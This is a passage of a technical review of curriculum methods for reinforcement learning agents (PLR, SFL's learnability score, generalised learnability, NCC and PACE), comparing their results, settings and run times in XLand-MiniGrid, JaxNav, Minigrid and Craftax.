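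Most of the selection must therefore have happened within the buffer. With rank-based sampling at these settings, the top-ranked ruleset gets about 6% of each replay round, or around 500 of the 8,192 copies. Object positions differ between those copies, but the hidden rules are the same. Under uniform sampling, almost every copy has its own ruleset.

PLR's replays added about 3% to the running time. On one GPU, a run took 4 hours 43 minutes with uniform sampling and 4 hours 52 minutes with PLR.

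Rutherford and colleagues measured mean return on a set of evaluation rulesets during training, and worst-case success (CVaR) on sampled rulesets. CVaR partly addresses Nikulin and colleagues' objection to averages. At α = 20, it is stricter than the 20th percentile because it averages success over all the rulesets below that point.

Rutherford and colleagues report that SFL outperformed both PLR and uniform sampling on the two measures. They plot all three methods with standard errors, but they print no scores and do not rank PLR against uniform sampling in the text. Their written results therefore don't establish whether PLR did better than uniform sampling, worse, or the same.

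Five seeds would also make a small difference hard to detect. If two methods have the same standard error, the gap between their means must be at least about 3.3 times that error to be significant at the 5% level in an ordinary t-test.

In the paper's appendix, Rutherford and colleagues write that "Uniform" outperformed all the UED methods in XLand-MiniGrid. "Uniform" here is a variant of SFL that gives the same score to every ruleset the agent solves sometimes but not always. It excludes rulesets that the agent always or never solves, so this result is not the missing comparison with drawing rulesets uniformly from the database.

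### Which version of PLR it was

In Craftax, ordinary PLR beat uniform sampling and robust PLR did not, so it matters which version Rutherford and colleagues ran in XLand-MiniGrid. They don't say outright, but their timing tables suggest it was ordinary PLR. The tables for two other environments list "PLR" and "RobustPLR" separately, while the XLand-MiniGrid table lists only "PLR".

The run times aren't enough to answer the question. At a replay rate of 0.5 in a robot navigation environment, robust PLR took 84 minutes and ordinary PLR took 42. At a replay rate of 0.95, robust PLR needs only about 5% more simulator steps.

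The distinction also matters less because the replay rate is high. At 0.95, ordinary PLR spends only one twentieth of its training on new random levels, compared with half in Craftax. Whichever version Rutherford and colleagues used was much closer to robust PLR than to the version that won in Craftax.

The search included a replay rate of 0.5, but 0.95 performed better. This is a little surprising because Monette, Letcher and colleagues (2025) observe in *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* that PLR and similar methods tend to work best when the agent also trains on some unfiltered random levels. XLand-MiniGrid may be an exception, since every task its generator produces has a solution path and the high setting has plenty of difficult tasks. Alternatively, the single-seed search may have picked the wrong value.

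### What PLR replayed

Rutherford and colleagues also tracked the average number of rules in the rulesets in PLR's buffer. This average was about the same as for uniform sampling at the start of training, then fell as training went on. They interpret this as PLR moving toward easier rulesets.

A possible reason is that MaxMC can't estimate regret well on levels that the agent has never solved. Early in training, the agent has solved almost no rulesets, so the ranking mostly reflects noise in the value function and the buffer resembles a random sample. Later, rulesets that the agent has solved at least once can move up the ranking, and these probably have fewer rules on average. Rutherford and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it would account for the pattern they saw.

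SFL's rulesets had even fewer rules than PLR's, and well below the average for random rulesets throughout training, yet SFL produced the better agents. The rule counts alone therefore don't support the explanation that PLR fell behind SFL because it replayed tasks that were too easy. Simpler rulesets may be exactly what an agent needs when it fails at most of the high set. Whether they help depends on whether the agent has already mastered them, which can't be determined from a rule count.

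The number of rules is also a rough measure of difficulty, because it includes distractors. If a ruleset has one useful rule and four distractors, the agent needs to trigger one rule and avoid the other four. If all five rules are useful, it may have to trigger all of them in a workable order before it gets any reward. Rutherford and colleagues note that a picture of an XLand-MiniGrid level doesn't show how hard it is.

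### A second comparison from the same circle

The only other comparison of PLR and uniform sampling found so far on this benchmark is by Monette and colleagues, who also tested SFL and a new method called NCC, with ten seeds per method. NCC had a considerably higher success rate than the earlier methods when it selected rulesets by learnability. Like the 2024 paper, theirs plots the results for PLR and uniform sampling as curves without ranking the two in the text.

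Monette and colleagues took most of their settings from the earlier experiments but changed some that affect PLR. Their buffer held only 4,000 rulesets, a tenth of the earlier size and fewer than the 8,192 copies of the environment. In every replay round, more than half of the copies therefore had to share a ruleset with another copy. Rutherford and colleagues had not tried a buffer smaller than 20,000 in XLand-MiniGrid, so it is unclear whether the smaller buffer hurt PLR.

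They also trained PLR and uniform sampling with a learning rate of 0.0001, while SFL kept the earlier rate of 0.001, which complicates any comparison with SFL. The comparison between PLR and uniform sampling is cleaner because they used the same PPO settings. Their run times were again close, at 2 hours 48 minutes for PLR and 2 hours 42 minutes for uniform sampling.

Other researchers use XLand-MiniGrid to study different questions. *Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration* (2026), for example, uses it to test agents that first train on goals they set for themselves.

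The two comparisons are not independent. Michael Beukman, Alexander Rutherford and Jakob Foerster co-wrote both papers, and Beukman and Foerster also co-wrote the Craftax paper. The second paper reuses the first's benchmark, evaluation method and many of its settings. An error or an unlucky choice in the shared settings could affect both XLand-MiniGrid results, so a replication by an unconnected group would be more informative than running more seeds in the same setup.

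## Sampling levels the agent solves only sometimes

Sampling For Learnability (SFL), the method that beat both PLR and uniform sampling in XLand-MiniGrid, lets the agent play thousands of random levels, counts the successes on each, and trains it on the levels it solves only sometimes. SFL doesn't estimate regret. Rutherford and colleagues report that it did better than uniform sampling and the regret-based methods in all four settings they tested. In two of the four, almost all of the advantage came from a small share of difficult levels.

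### Learnability

If the agent succeeds on a level with probability p, the *learnability* of that level is

$$p(1-p).$$

It is 0 when the agent always fails or always succeeds, and peaks at 0.25 when the agent succeeds half the time.

The idea of practising on tasks of medium difficulty is older than the learnability formula. In *Automatic Goal Generation for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Florensa, Held and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots to reach many different positions. They defined *goals of intermediate difficulty* as those the robot reached between 10% and 90% of the time, and trained a neural network to propose goals uniformly from that band. Any lower limit under 25% and any upper limit over 75% gave much the same result. Within the band, a goal with a success rate of 15% counts as much as one with 50%, whereas learnability scores the second about twice as high as the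 first.

Rutherford and colleagues justify the formula as a rough estimate of how much the agent can be expected to improve on a level. The factor p measures how often the agent has a success to learn from, and 1 − p measures how much its success rate could still rise. A level with p = 0.01 leaves a lot of room for improvement, but the agent needs 100 attempts on average to get its first success. They also point out that p(1 − p) is the variance of the result when a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0, so the most learnable levels are those where the agent's results are least consistent.

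The remaining argument is a theorem. Tzannetos, Gomes Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Proximal Curriculum for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, analysed a very simple case in which each task lasts one step and offers two actions, one that reaches the goal and one that does nothing. The agent learns with REINFORCE, an early relative of PPO that makes an action more likely in proportion to the reward that followed it. Progress is the reduction in the distance between the agent's parameters and those of an ideal policy. The expected progress from one attempt is then

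$$2\eta\,p(1-p),$$

where η is the learning rate.

A failed attempt earns no reward, so REINFORCE changes nothing, and the agent makes progress only with probability p. After a success, each of the task's two parameters moves by η(1 − p), so the update shrinks as the right action becomes more likely. With η = 0.1, the expected progress is 0.05 at p = 0.5 and 0.018 at p = 0.1 or p = 0.9. Always choosing the most learnable task is therefore the greedy strategy, which maximizes expected progress on the next attempt.

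The theorem assumes that practice on one task has no effect on any other. UED relies on the opposite, since the agent practises on some levels to prepare for others it has never met. Practice on a level the agent has nearly mastered might still improve its play elsewhere, and p(1 − p) does not include this benefit. Tzannetos and colleagues leave related tasks to future work. Their result makes the formula plausible for UED, but experiments are needed to justify using it there.

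Here is how the score behaves on five levels. The regret column assumes a reward of 1 for success and no discounting.

| Success rate p | Learnability | Regret, if the level is solvable | Chance that 10 episodes give a score of 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.9 | 35% |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.2% |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.1 | 35% |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 100% |

Learnability is the same for levels with success rates of 0.1 and 0.9, although regret is nine times higher at 0.1. The two measures differ most on solvable levels that the agent never solves, where regret is at its maximum and learnability is zero.

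### The SFL procedure

SFL alternates between selecting levels and training on them. To select levels, the program does the following:

1. Draw N random levels from the generator.
2. Let the agent play each of them for L steps, without training on the experience.
3. Work out the agent's success rate p on each level, and from it p(1 − p).
4. Keep the K levels with the highest learnability as the new buffer and discard the old one.

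It then runs T rounds of training before it selects again. Each round has three steps:

1. Fill a share ρ of the simulator copies with levels drawn uniformly from the buffer. (This ρ has nothing to do with the staleness weight in PLR.)
2. Fill the other copies with new random levels.
3. Let the agent play in all the copies and update the policy.

SFL can go wrong in fewer ways than PLR. Its level selection doesn't depend on the value function, and it scores all N levels with the same version of the agent, so it needs no staleness term.

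Rutherford and colleagues give a set of default settings that they found to work well across environments, but their main experiments depart from it in several places:

| Setting | Default | JaxNav | Minigrid | XLand-MiniGrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levels sampled, N | 5,000 | 5,000 | 25,000 | 40,000 |
| Steps on each level, L | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 5,070 |
| Levels kept, K | 1,000 | 100 | 1,000 | 8,192 |
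| Share of sampled levels kept | 20% | 2% | 4% | 20% |
| Training rounds per selection, T | 50 | 50 | 100 | 4 |
| Share of training levels from the buffer, ρ | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

A round is one PPO update in the first three columns, but in XLand-MiniGrid it consists of 128 updates.

K and ρ strongly affect how often the agent trains on each level. With the default settings and 256 simulator copies, each level in the buffer is assigned to a simulator copy about 6 times during the 50 rounds before the next selection. With the settings for JaxNav, a robot navigation task, it is assigned 128 times. The agent then trains repeatedly on a small set of levels and never on freshly drawn ones.

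### Noise in the success rate

SFL has to estimate p from a limited number of episodes. In XLand-MiniGrid, 5,070 steps cover exactly ten maximum-length attempts, or more if the agent finishes early.

A level with a true success rate of 0.05 has a learnability of 0.0475. In ten attempts, the agent succeeds at least once about 40% of the time. A single success gives an estimated p of 0.1 and a score of 0.09, almost twice the true learnability. In the other 60% of cases, the score is 0, the same as for an impossible level.

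The harm this does depends on how many levels SFL keeps. A level scores 0.21 or more if the agent succeeds in three to seven of ten attempts, which happens only about 1% of the time when p = 0.05. If SFL keeps just the top 2% of levels, as in JaxNav, it will probably keep few such levels. In XLand-MiniGrid it keeps a fifth of the rulesets and the agents fail most attempts, so one lucky success may be enough for a ruleset to be kept. SFL uses new attempts for each selection, so a lucky score lasts only until the next one.

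### JaxNav

Rutherford and colleagues built JaxNav to bring UED closer to real robotics. It simulates a wheeled robot, half a metre wide, that must reach a goal without hitting anything. The map is 11 metres square, and walls fill up to 60% of its one-metre cells. The robot measures distances of up to 6 metres with LiDAR, a laser sensor, and sets its forward speed and turning rate ten times a second.

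The robot earns 4 points for reaching the goal and loses 4 for a collision. It also gets small rewards and penalties along the way, for example for moving closer to the goal or passing too near an obstacle. SFL selects levels based only on whether the robot reached the goal. The generator can place walls so that no route exists, but SFL filters out such maps automatically because their success rate is always 0.

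In the multi-agent version, four robots share a map and must also avoid each other. SFL adds up p(1 − p) over the four robots, so it can select a map where one robot has no route, provided the others reach their goals some of the time.

### Results in the four settings

Rutherford and colleagues used ten random seeds for single-agent JaxNav and for Minigrid, a set of small mazes with up to 60 wall blocks, and five for multi-agent JaxNav and XLand-MiniGrid. In each experiment, all methods used the same PPO hyperparameters, which for JaxNav came from a search with uniform sampling. SFL also got fewer tuning runs in JaxNav (60) than PLR (90) or ACCEL (270), so poorly tuned baselines are unlikely to explain its lead there.

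In single-agent JaxNav, every method solved between 96% and 99% of solvable random levels on average. The methods differed clearly only in worst-case success (CVaR), where SFL was ahead over a wide range of α. Only an oracle that knew the true regret matched it.

The paper plots these results without printing the scores, but its pairwise comparisons include counts of levels, grouped by success rate in steps of 10 percentage points. Adding them up gives the number of levels, out of 10,000 solvable ones, on which each method's agents succeeded less than about 90% of the time:

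| Method | Single-agent JaxNav | Multi-agent JaxNav | Minigrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFL | 203 | 1,716 | 136 |
| Uniform sampling | 614 | 2,904 | 357 |
| PLR with MaxMC | 375 | 3,157 | 180 |
| PLR with PVL | no count | 3,493 | no count |
| ACCEL with MaxMC | 541 | 5,057 | 164 |
| Robust PLR | no count | no count | 152 |
| Robust ACCEL | no count | no count | 160 |

These counts use success rates averaged over seeds, whereas CVaR is computed on each trained agent's own worst levels, so the two measures won't match exactly.

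In single-agent JaxNav, SFL left a third as many weak levels as uniform sampling. The difference was larger for levels the agents almost never solved. Agents trained with uniform sampling succeeded less than about 10% of the time on 179 levels, compared with 28 for SFL. Both are small shares of the 10,000 levels, so SFL would do little for average success here. It would be more useful to someone who has to rely on the robot in awkward spaces.

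PLR and ACCEL also beat uniform sampling on this count, so regret-based selection helped to some extent in single-agent JaxNav.

The same is true in Minigrid. All methods solved more than 99% of levels on average, and the regret-based methods left about half as many weak levels as uniform sampling. Their totals were close to SFL's, with 152 weak levels for robust PLR and 136 for SFL. Rutherford and colleagues report that SFL significantly outperformed all other methods on worst-case success, so its lead over the robust methods probably comes from the very worst mazes. On a set of hand-designed mazes, most methods did about equally well.

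A further test used 10,000 random levels with at most half the usual number of obstacles. SFL kept its advantage in JaxNav, where steering around even a few obstacles can be difficult. In Minigrid the methods performed nearly equally, though the robust versions of PLR and ACCEL did slightly better than the rest on the worst levels. The Minigrid results are therefore a good reason to select levels by some method, but only a weak reason to prefer learnability to regret.

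The results in multi-agent JaxNav are much closer to those in Craftax. PLR with either regret estimate left more weak levels than uniform sampling did. ACCEL, which also produced the worst variant in Craftax, left about 74% more than uniform sampling, and SFL left about 40% fewer. SFL also had the highest success rate on a set of hand-designed maps with one to ten robots.

In XLand-MiniGrid, unlike the other three, the agents were still failing most of the time. The chart of worst-case success, which includes the average over all sampled rulesets, goes up to only 25%, so even the agents trained with SFL failed at least three quarters of the time on average. In single-agent JaxNav and Minigrid, SFL mostly helped the agent solve the last difficult levels after it had mastered the rest. In XLand-MiniGrid, SFL also raised the average return, which makes sense if a random ruleset is usually too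 hard for the agent to learn from.

Most of this evidence comes from the paper that introduced SFL, JaxNav and the worst-case measure. Among later work, *Kinetix* (2024) trains agents on randomly generated physics puzzles, selects levels with SFL, and reports that PLR and ACCEL did not improve on uniform sampling in preliminary runs. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) adopts the p(1 − p) score, and *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?* (2026) tests SFL, robust PLR and ACCEL on simulated four-legged robots.

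### The cost of the extra rollouts

SFL plays thousands of levels only to score them, and in JaxNav this scoring takes more simulator steps than the training itself. SFL's better results could therefore come from using more experience.

Estimating success rates can take prohibitively long on a slow simulator. When Tzannetos and colleagues did this by playing every task in a pool of 100, one million steps of training required 17.4 million steps in total, and the run took 156 minutes. They also tried a version that uses the value function's prediction in place of p. It needed no extra steps and finished in 20 minutes, but its final success rate was 71%, compared with 84% for the slower version and 36% for uniform sampling.

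JAX makes the extra steps much cheaper, as the run times of Rutherford and colleagues show:

| Method | Single-agent JaxNav | Minigrid | XLand-MiniGrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform sampling | 41 min 33 s | 28 min 11 s | 4 h 43 min |
| PLR | 41 min 48 s | 29 min 19 s | 4 h 52 min |
| ACCEL | 42 min 9 s | 29 min 28 s | not applicable |
| SFL | 45 min 45 s | 28 min 32 s | 4 h 51 min |
| Robust PLR | 83 min 48 s | 39 min 17 s | not reported |
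| Robust ACCEL | 97 min 59 s | 33 min 39 s | not reported |

SFL took 10% longer than uniform sampling in JaxNav and 1% longer in Minigrid. The added time is small because the GPU can run 25,000 levels in parallel about as fast as a few hundred, and selection requires no gradient calculations, which are the slow part of training. In one timed Minigrid iteration, selection took 2.2 seconds and training took 35. PLR's training step took 37.5 seconds because it also has to score levels and maintain the buffer, so SFL was slightly faster than PLR overall.

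Rutherford and colleagues also gave SFL fewer policy updates, so that its run time matched ACCEL's in single-agent JaxNav and PLR's in XLand-MiniGrid. SFL won in both environments with less training, which answers the objection with respect to computing time.

The multi-agent comparison is less fair because every method got the same number of policy updates, even though on one type of GPU an SFL run took about 25 hours and an ACCEL run took about 18. Rutherford and colleagues did not report how well the other methods would have done with 38% more time. ACCEL was so far behind that the extra time seems unlikely to have made it competitive, but uniform sampling might have caught up somewhat.

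The objection still holds if simulator steps are scarce. *Learning to Reason at the Frontier of Learnability* (2025) applies the idea to language models practising reasoning problems, where each attempt requires a large model to generate text. To save computation, it also trains on the attempts used to measure learnability, whereas SFL discards them.

### Which settings matter

Rutherford and colleagues varied SFL's settings one at a time in single-agent JaxNav and Minigrid, with three seeds each, and measured worst-case success.

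In JaxNav, a buffer of 100 levels worked better than one of 1,000 or 5,000. The SFL paper suggests that the agent may need to repeat each level more often because the task is harder. Learnable levels are also probably too scarce to fill a larger buffer. Over three training runs, probably in JaxNav, the average learnability of all sampled levels was about 0.01, while the levels SFL selected averaged 0.22. At that average, a sample of 5,000 levels has a total learnability of about 50, so the best 1,000 can't average much more than 0.05. A larger buffer therefore has to include many levels that the agent always or never solves, and a buffer of 5,000 keeps every sampled level, with no selection at all.

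Choosing levels from the buffer in order of learnability, instead of at random, helped about as much as shrinking the buffer. In Minigrid, buffers of 100 and 1,000 levels gave about the same results.

Longer gaps between selections (T) made the results worse, presumably because the agent keeps playing the selected levels after mastering them. The JaxNav runs lasted 2,250 updates, which allows 45 selections when T is 50 but only two when T is 2,000, and the first selection uses an untrained agent. Very short gaps require more computation.

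The best share of random levels differed between JaxNav and Minigrid. In JaxNav, the agent did better when more of its levels came from the buffer, while in Minigrid an even mix of random and buffer levels was slightly better than the buffer alone. The Craftax results also differed from earlier maze results on whether PLR should train on random levels, so the best choice may depend on the environment.

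Sampling more levels helped, although part of this improvement was largely to be expected. The smallest sample, 500 levels, was below the buffer's default size of 1,000, so no selection took place at that setting. The number of steps on each level mattered less. In JaxNav, 1,000 steps gave slightly worse results than 2,000, but 4,000 gave no further improvement, which suggests that noise in the estimated success rates was not a serious problem there.

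### Binary outcomes and chance

SFL needs every episode to end in success or failure, but Craftax has no such outcome. If success meant completing all the achievements, p would be 0 on every level and SFL would have no basis for choosing between them. Rutherford and colleagues suggest using the variance of the returns from repeated play instead, and Monette and colleagues later developed a similar score.

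The other condition is that the environment is deterministic, so the same actions on the same level always have the same result. Suppose a maze has a door that opens in half of all episodes, whatever the agent does. An agent that already plays perfectly succeeds half the time, so the maze gets the maximum learnability of 0.25, and SFL keeps selecting it although the agent has nothing left to learn.

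The more general form of the theorem by Tzannetos and colleagues avoids this mistake. It gives the expected progress as

$$2\eta\,p\left(1-\frac{p}{p^*}\right),$$

where p* is the best success rate that any policy can achieve on the task. For the maze with the door, p and p* are both 0.5, so the expected progress is 0. But p*, like true regret, can't be computed without the optimal policy. In practice Tzannetos and colleagues simply set p* to 1. That is correct for every solvable level in a deterministic environment, and unsolvable levels get a score of 0 anyway because p is 0.

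In XLand-MiniGrid, learnability can be above zero even when the agent can't do any better, although the rules are deterministic. The agent can't see those rules, so even an ideal agent might fail its first attempt at a ruleset while it explores and then succeed on the next nine. If all ten attempts count, p is 0.9 and the learnability is 0.09.

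## Extending learnability to Craftax's graded rewards

A Craftax episode ends with a point total, so there is no success rate p from which to compute p(1 − p). Counting every episode above a threshold, such as 30 points, as a success would provide one, but an episode worth 29 points would then count the same as one worth 3, and the threshold would have to rise as the agent improved.

Two later papers score Craftax levels differently. Monette and colleagues adapted learnability to graded rewards, and Yuan and colleagues measured how much the agent's network changes when it trains on a level. Both groups also reran uniform sampling and PLR in Craftax, and both found that PLR performed worse than uniform sampling.

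### Generalised learnability

Rutherford and colleagues suggested extending learnability to graded rewards by favouring levels where the agent's returns vary most. This is the obvious extension because p(1 − p) is a variance.

Variance is a less reliable guide to learnability when rewards are graded. A level the agent nearly always fails must have a low variance if there are only two outcomes, but it can have a high variance with graded rewards. For example, if the agent usually dies within minutes but occasionally gets into the dungeon, its average return is low but its returns are widely spread. Monette and colleagues found that in several environments the levels where agents did very badly had a high variance, so selecting by variance alone would train the agent on levels that are still too hard for it.

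Their *generalised learnability* score therefore multiplies the spread of returns by a weight that shrinks as a level's average return moves away from the typical one:

$$S_i=\sigma_i\cdot\frac{1}{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}}\exp\left(-\frac{(\mu_i-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

Here $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are the mean and standard deviation of the agent's returns on level $i$, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the $\mu_i$ across the buffer. The second factor is a Gaussian centred on $\mu$.

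Suppose the buffer has a mean return of 27 points and a standard deviation of 4, and the agent plays three of its levels four times each:

| Level | Returns | Mean | Variance | Standard deviation | Gaussian weight | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 23, 23, 31, 31 | 27 | 16 | 4 | 0.100 | 0.40 |
| B | 9, 9, 25, 25 | 17 | 64 | 8 | 0.004 | 0.04 |
| C | 28, 28, 34, 34 | 31 | 9 | 3 | 0.060 | 0.18 |

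Level B has four times the variance of level A, but its mean is 2.5 standard deviations below the buffer's, and its final score is less than a tenth of A's. Level C scores higher than B despite having the lowest variance of the three.

The target return changes with the agent's average return, so when that average rises from 27 to 35, levels with average returns near 35 get the highest weight. The score therefore isn't an exact generalisation of p(1 − p). In a maze environment where the agent succeeds 95% of the time on average, the Gaussian weight is highest for levels with a 95% success rate, while p(1 − p) is highest for levels the agent solves half the time.

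Monette and colleagues checked the score by running a Minigrid agent, a quarter of the way through its training, on 5,000 random mazes. The score picked out mazes of intermediate difficulty. Craftax has no equivalent check because it has no success rate to compare the score with. Monette and colleagues concede that the score could favour levels that merely offer a wide range of rewards, although they did not find this a problem in practice.

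The score also keeps learnability's assumption that the environment is deterministic. Craftax is only partly deterministic because creatures appear and move at random, so some of the spread in returns comes from luck that training can't remove.

### NCC: learning a probability for each level

Monette and colleagues put their new score directly into SFL, an existing method, which then sampled 20,000 Craftax levels at each selection and kept the best 4,000. They also developed their own method, NCC ("nonconvex-concave"), which replaces PLR's ranking formula with learned probabilities.

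NCC gives each level $i$ in the buffer a probability $y_i$, and all levels start out equally likely. In each round, the program draws training levels according to these probabilities, has the agent play every level in the buffer to get fresh scores, trains the agent on the drawn levels, and adjusts the probabilities to increase

$$\sum_i y_i S_i+\alpha H(y),\qquad H(y)=-\sum_i y_i\log y_i.$$

The first term is the average score of the levels the agent will train on. Maximizing it alone would put all the probability on the highest-scoring level. The second term is the *entropy*, which is largest when all levels are equally likely and zero when one level has all the probability. α sets the weight of this second term.

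If the scores are fixed, the best probabilities are proportional to $\exp(S_i/\alpha)$. If levels A, B and C were the whole buffer, α = 0.5 would give them probabilities of 47%, 23% and 30%. At α = 0.05, A would get almost 99%.

NCC approaches these values in small steps by *projected gradient ascent*. With equal starting probabilities of 1/3 and a step size of 0.1, the program adds a tenth of each level's score to its probability, which gives 0.373 for A, 0.337 for B and 0.351 for C. (The entropy term has no effect at this point because it changes all three equally.) These numbers add up to 1.06, so the program moves to the nearest valid set of probabilities by subtracting about 0.02 from each, which gives 0.353, 0.316 and 0.331. If subtraction would make a probability negative, the projection sets it to zero.

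PLR relies on old scores and uses staleness to compensate, whereas NCC rescores the entire buffer every time. Monette (2025), in *On Unsupervised Environment Design*, warns that this much evaluation may be infeasible in some environments, particularly those not written in JAX.

### What the convergence theorem covers

NCC was designed around the convergence guarantee that earlier UED methods lacked. Monette and colleagues prove that a simplified version of NCC reaches a policy that is *ε-stationary*. This means that, against the level probabilities that are best for the chooser, the slope of the objective with respect to the agent's parameters is smaller than ε, so small changes to the policy would barely improve it. The number of rounds required is at most of the order of

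$$\frac{\Delta\ell^3}{\alpha^2\epsilon^2}+\frac{\ell^3}{\alpha\epsilon^4},$$

where Δ measures how far the first policy is from the best one and ℓ limits how abruptly the slope can change.

The entropy term makes the proof possible by giving the chooser's problem a single peak, which gradient ascent can find reliably. The agent's problem lacks this property because its policy is a neural network. The theorem therefore requires the agent to learn much more slowly than the probabilities change, so that the chooser can adjust as the agent changes.

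A stationary policy may still be poor, since it could be stuck at a local optimum. The theorem also guarantees only that some policy during training will qualify, not necessarily the last. The bound is of little use for estimating training time, because ℓ grows with the square of the maximum episode length. If episodes become ten times longer, the bound grows about a millionfold.

More importantly for Craftax, the theorem covers regret but not learnability. Regret gives the agent and the level chooser opposing goals, because any gain in the agent's return on a level reduces regret by the same amount. But both can gain under learnability, which rises from 0.09 to 0.25 when the agent's success rate on a level rises from 0.1 to 0.5. Monette and colleagues leave the theory of this case to future work.

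The proof also requires a fixed buffer and plain gradient steps, while the main experiments used PPO with an adaptive optimiser and, outside Craftax, a buffer that took in new levels every round. The XLand-MiniGrid settings list α as 0, which removes the entropy term and makes the bound infinite. Monette and colleagues acknowledge that the practical method isn't provably convergent, so the Craftax and XLand-MiniGrid results have to be judged as experiments, without support from the proof.

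### NCC and generalised SFL in Craftax

Monette and colleagues ran each method with ten seeds and kept the 2024 arrangement of inner rollouts. NCC and SFL with generalised learnability performed about equally well, and both beat PLR with MaxMC, which had performed best in 2024. Worst-case results roughly matched the averages.

The comparison also included uniform sampling, which did slightly better than PLR. Monette and colleagues gave PLR the same buffer size, temperature, staleness weight and replay rate as Matthews and colleagues had, so unusual replay settings don't explain why PLR's earlier lead disappeared. That lead may have been partly luck, or it may depend on details of PPO.

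Monette and colleagues plot reward over training but give no final scores, so it is unclear how far the learnability methods were ahead of uniform sampling. They claim a win over PLR but not over uniform sampling, and elsewhere they describe NCC's performance in Craftax as competitive.

The agents also trained under different PPO settings, depending on the method:

| PPO setting in Craftax | NCC and generalised SFL | PLR and uniform sampling |
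|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.0001 | 0.0002 |
| Discount factor γ | 0.995 | 0.99 |
| λ for weighting later errors | 0.95 | 0.9 |
| Passes over each batch of data | 4 | 5 |

The discount factor may matter most. A reward 100 steps away is discounted to about 61% of its value at γ = 0.995 and 37% at 0.99. In a long game with larger rewards underground, the higher γ could encourage the agent to go there whatever levels it trains on. A run of uniform sampling with the settings in the middle column would separate the effect of those settings from that of level selection, but Monette and colleagues don't describe one. Without that run, the advantage over PLR is only weak evidence for generalised learnability.

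NCC worked better in Craftax with a fixed buffer of 4,000 levels than with one that took in new levels during training. Uniform sampling would draw about 244,000 levels in a billion steps, so NCC performed comparably while training on a small fraction of that number. Monette and colleagues suggest that refreshing the buffer may be unnecessary where a large share of levels are good for training. They also found it useful to start with a diverse mix of levels and concentrate the probabilities later, so they divided α by the cube root of the round number, which reduced it to a fifth of its starting value by round 125.

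The extra evaluation made NCC the slowest method in Craftax:

| Method | Craftax | XLand-MiniGrid |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform sampling | 3 h 28 min | 2 h 42 min |
| PLR | 3 h 25 min | 2 h 48 min |
| SFL | 4 h 29 min | 9 h 17 min |
| NCC with PVL | 4 h 13 min | 2 h 53 min |
| NCC with learnability | 5 h 35 min | 3 h 32 min |

NCC with learnability took 61% longer than uniform sampling in Craftax. Uniform sampling might not have gained much from the extra time, though, because even ten billion steps barely improved the recurrent agent in the 2024 experiments.

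### NCC in XLand-MiniGrid

The evidence for learnability is stronger in XLand-MiniGrid, where NCC's lead over earlier methods was the largest that Monette and colleagues report. NCC had this lead only when it scored levels by learnability, not when it used the regret estimate PVL. The lead therefore can't come from NCC's learned probabilities alone.

The baselines included uniform sampling and PLR, which shared NCC's learning rate, discount factor and other main PPO settings. NCC used a different optimiser, an adaptive one meant for two-player problems, but its PVL version used the same one.

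NCC's buffer also changed much faster than in Craftax. In every round, the program scored 8,192 new rulesets and the 4,000 already in the buffer, then kept the 4,000 with the highest scores. Random rulesets are usually too hard for these agents, so such a large search probably helps in a way it doesn't in Craftax. NCC still took only 30% longer to run than uniform sampling, and well under half as long as SFL.

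### PACE: scoring levels by parameter change

*PACE*, the method of Yuan and colleagues, scores a level by how far one round of training on it would move the agent's policy parameters, without using returns. This assumes that the agent learns something from a level that changes its policy a lot.

The derivation takes a single training step. Let $w$ be the policy's parameters and $J_i(w)$ its expected return on level $i$. For a small step from $w_{old}$ to $w_{new}$, the improvement is approximately the gradient (the direction of steepest increase in $J_i$) multiplied by the step:

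$$J_i(w_{new})-J_i(w_{old})\approx\nabla J_i(w_{old})\cdot(w_{new}-w_{old}).$$

If the step follows the gradient with learning rate η, then $w_{new}-w_{old}=\eta\nabla J_i(w_{old})$. The gradient is the step divided by η, so the improvement is approximately

$$S_i=\frac{1}{\eta}\lVert w_{new}-w_{old}\rVert^2.$$

For a policy with two parameters, a gradient of (3, 4) and η = 0.01, the step is (0.03, 0.04). Its squared length is 0.0025, and dividing that by η gives a score of 0.25. The dot product of the gradient and the step is also 3 × 0.03 + 4 × 0.04 = 0.25.

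In the two-action task behind the learnability theorem, PACE ranks levels in the same order as learnability. Averaged over many attempts, each of the task's two parameters moves by ηp(1 − p), so the PACE score is 2η[p(1 − p)]². Unlike p(1 − p), PACE can be computed for any kind of reward.

Yuan and colleagues present the derivation as motivation for the score, not as an exact description of training. Their agents learn with PPO, which makes several passes over the data and shortens gradients that are too long. PPO also uses the value function to judge each action, so errors in the value function still influence the update, even though Yuan and colleagues say that the score avoids value estimation. An estimated gradient also contains noise, and because the score squares the change, noise in any direction raises the score. Like the learnability theorem, the derivation ignores any effect on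 other levels.

PACE is close to PLR except in how it scores levels. It uses the same kind of buffer and replay rule, and in Craftax the agent also trained on newly drawn levels, as in ordinary PLR. To score a level, the program makes a provisional update, records the size of the change, and discards the update. Scoring requires no further play, whereas an earlier method, MBeDED, measures improvement by playing the level again after the update.

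### A second rerun of the Craftax comparison

Yuan and colleagues tested PACE against uniform sampling, PLR, robust PLR and ACCEL with noise edits. They followed the 2024 protocol, with about 1.07 billion steps, ten seeds and 20 test levels. The mean rewards were:

| Method | Score | Trains on | Mean reward | Test levels where it beat uniform sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACE | parameter change | new and replayed | 31.2 | 18 of 20 |
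| Uniform sampling | none | new | 27.7 | – |
| PLR | absolute value error | new and replayed | 25.4 | 3 of 20 |
| Robust PLR | PVL | replayed | 23.8 | 2 of 20 |
| ACCEL | PVL | replayed | 22.7 | 0 of 20 |

All three older methods did worse than uniform sampling, although none had clearly done so in 2024. Ordinary PLR again did better than robust PLR.

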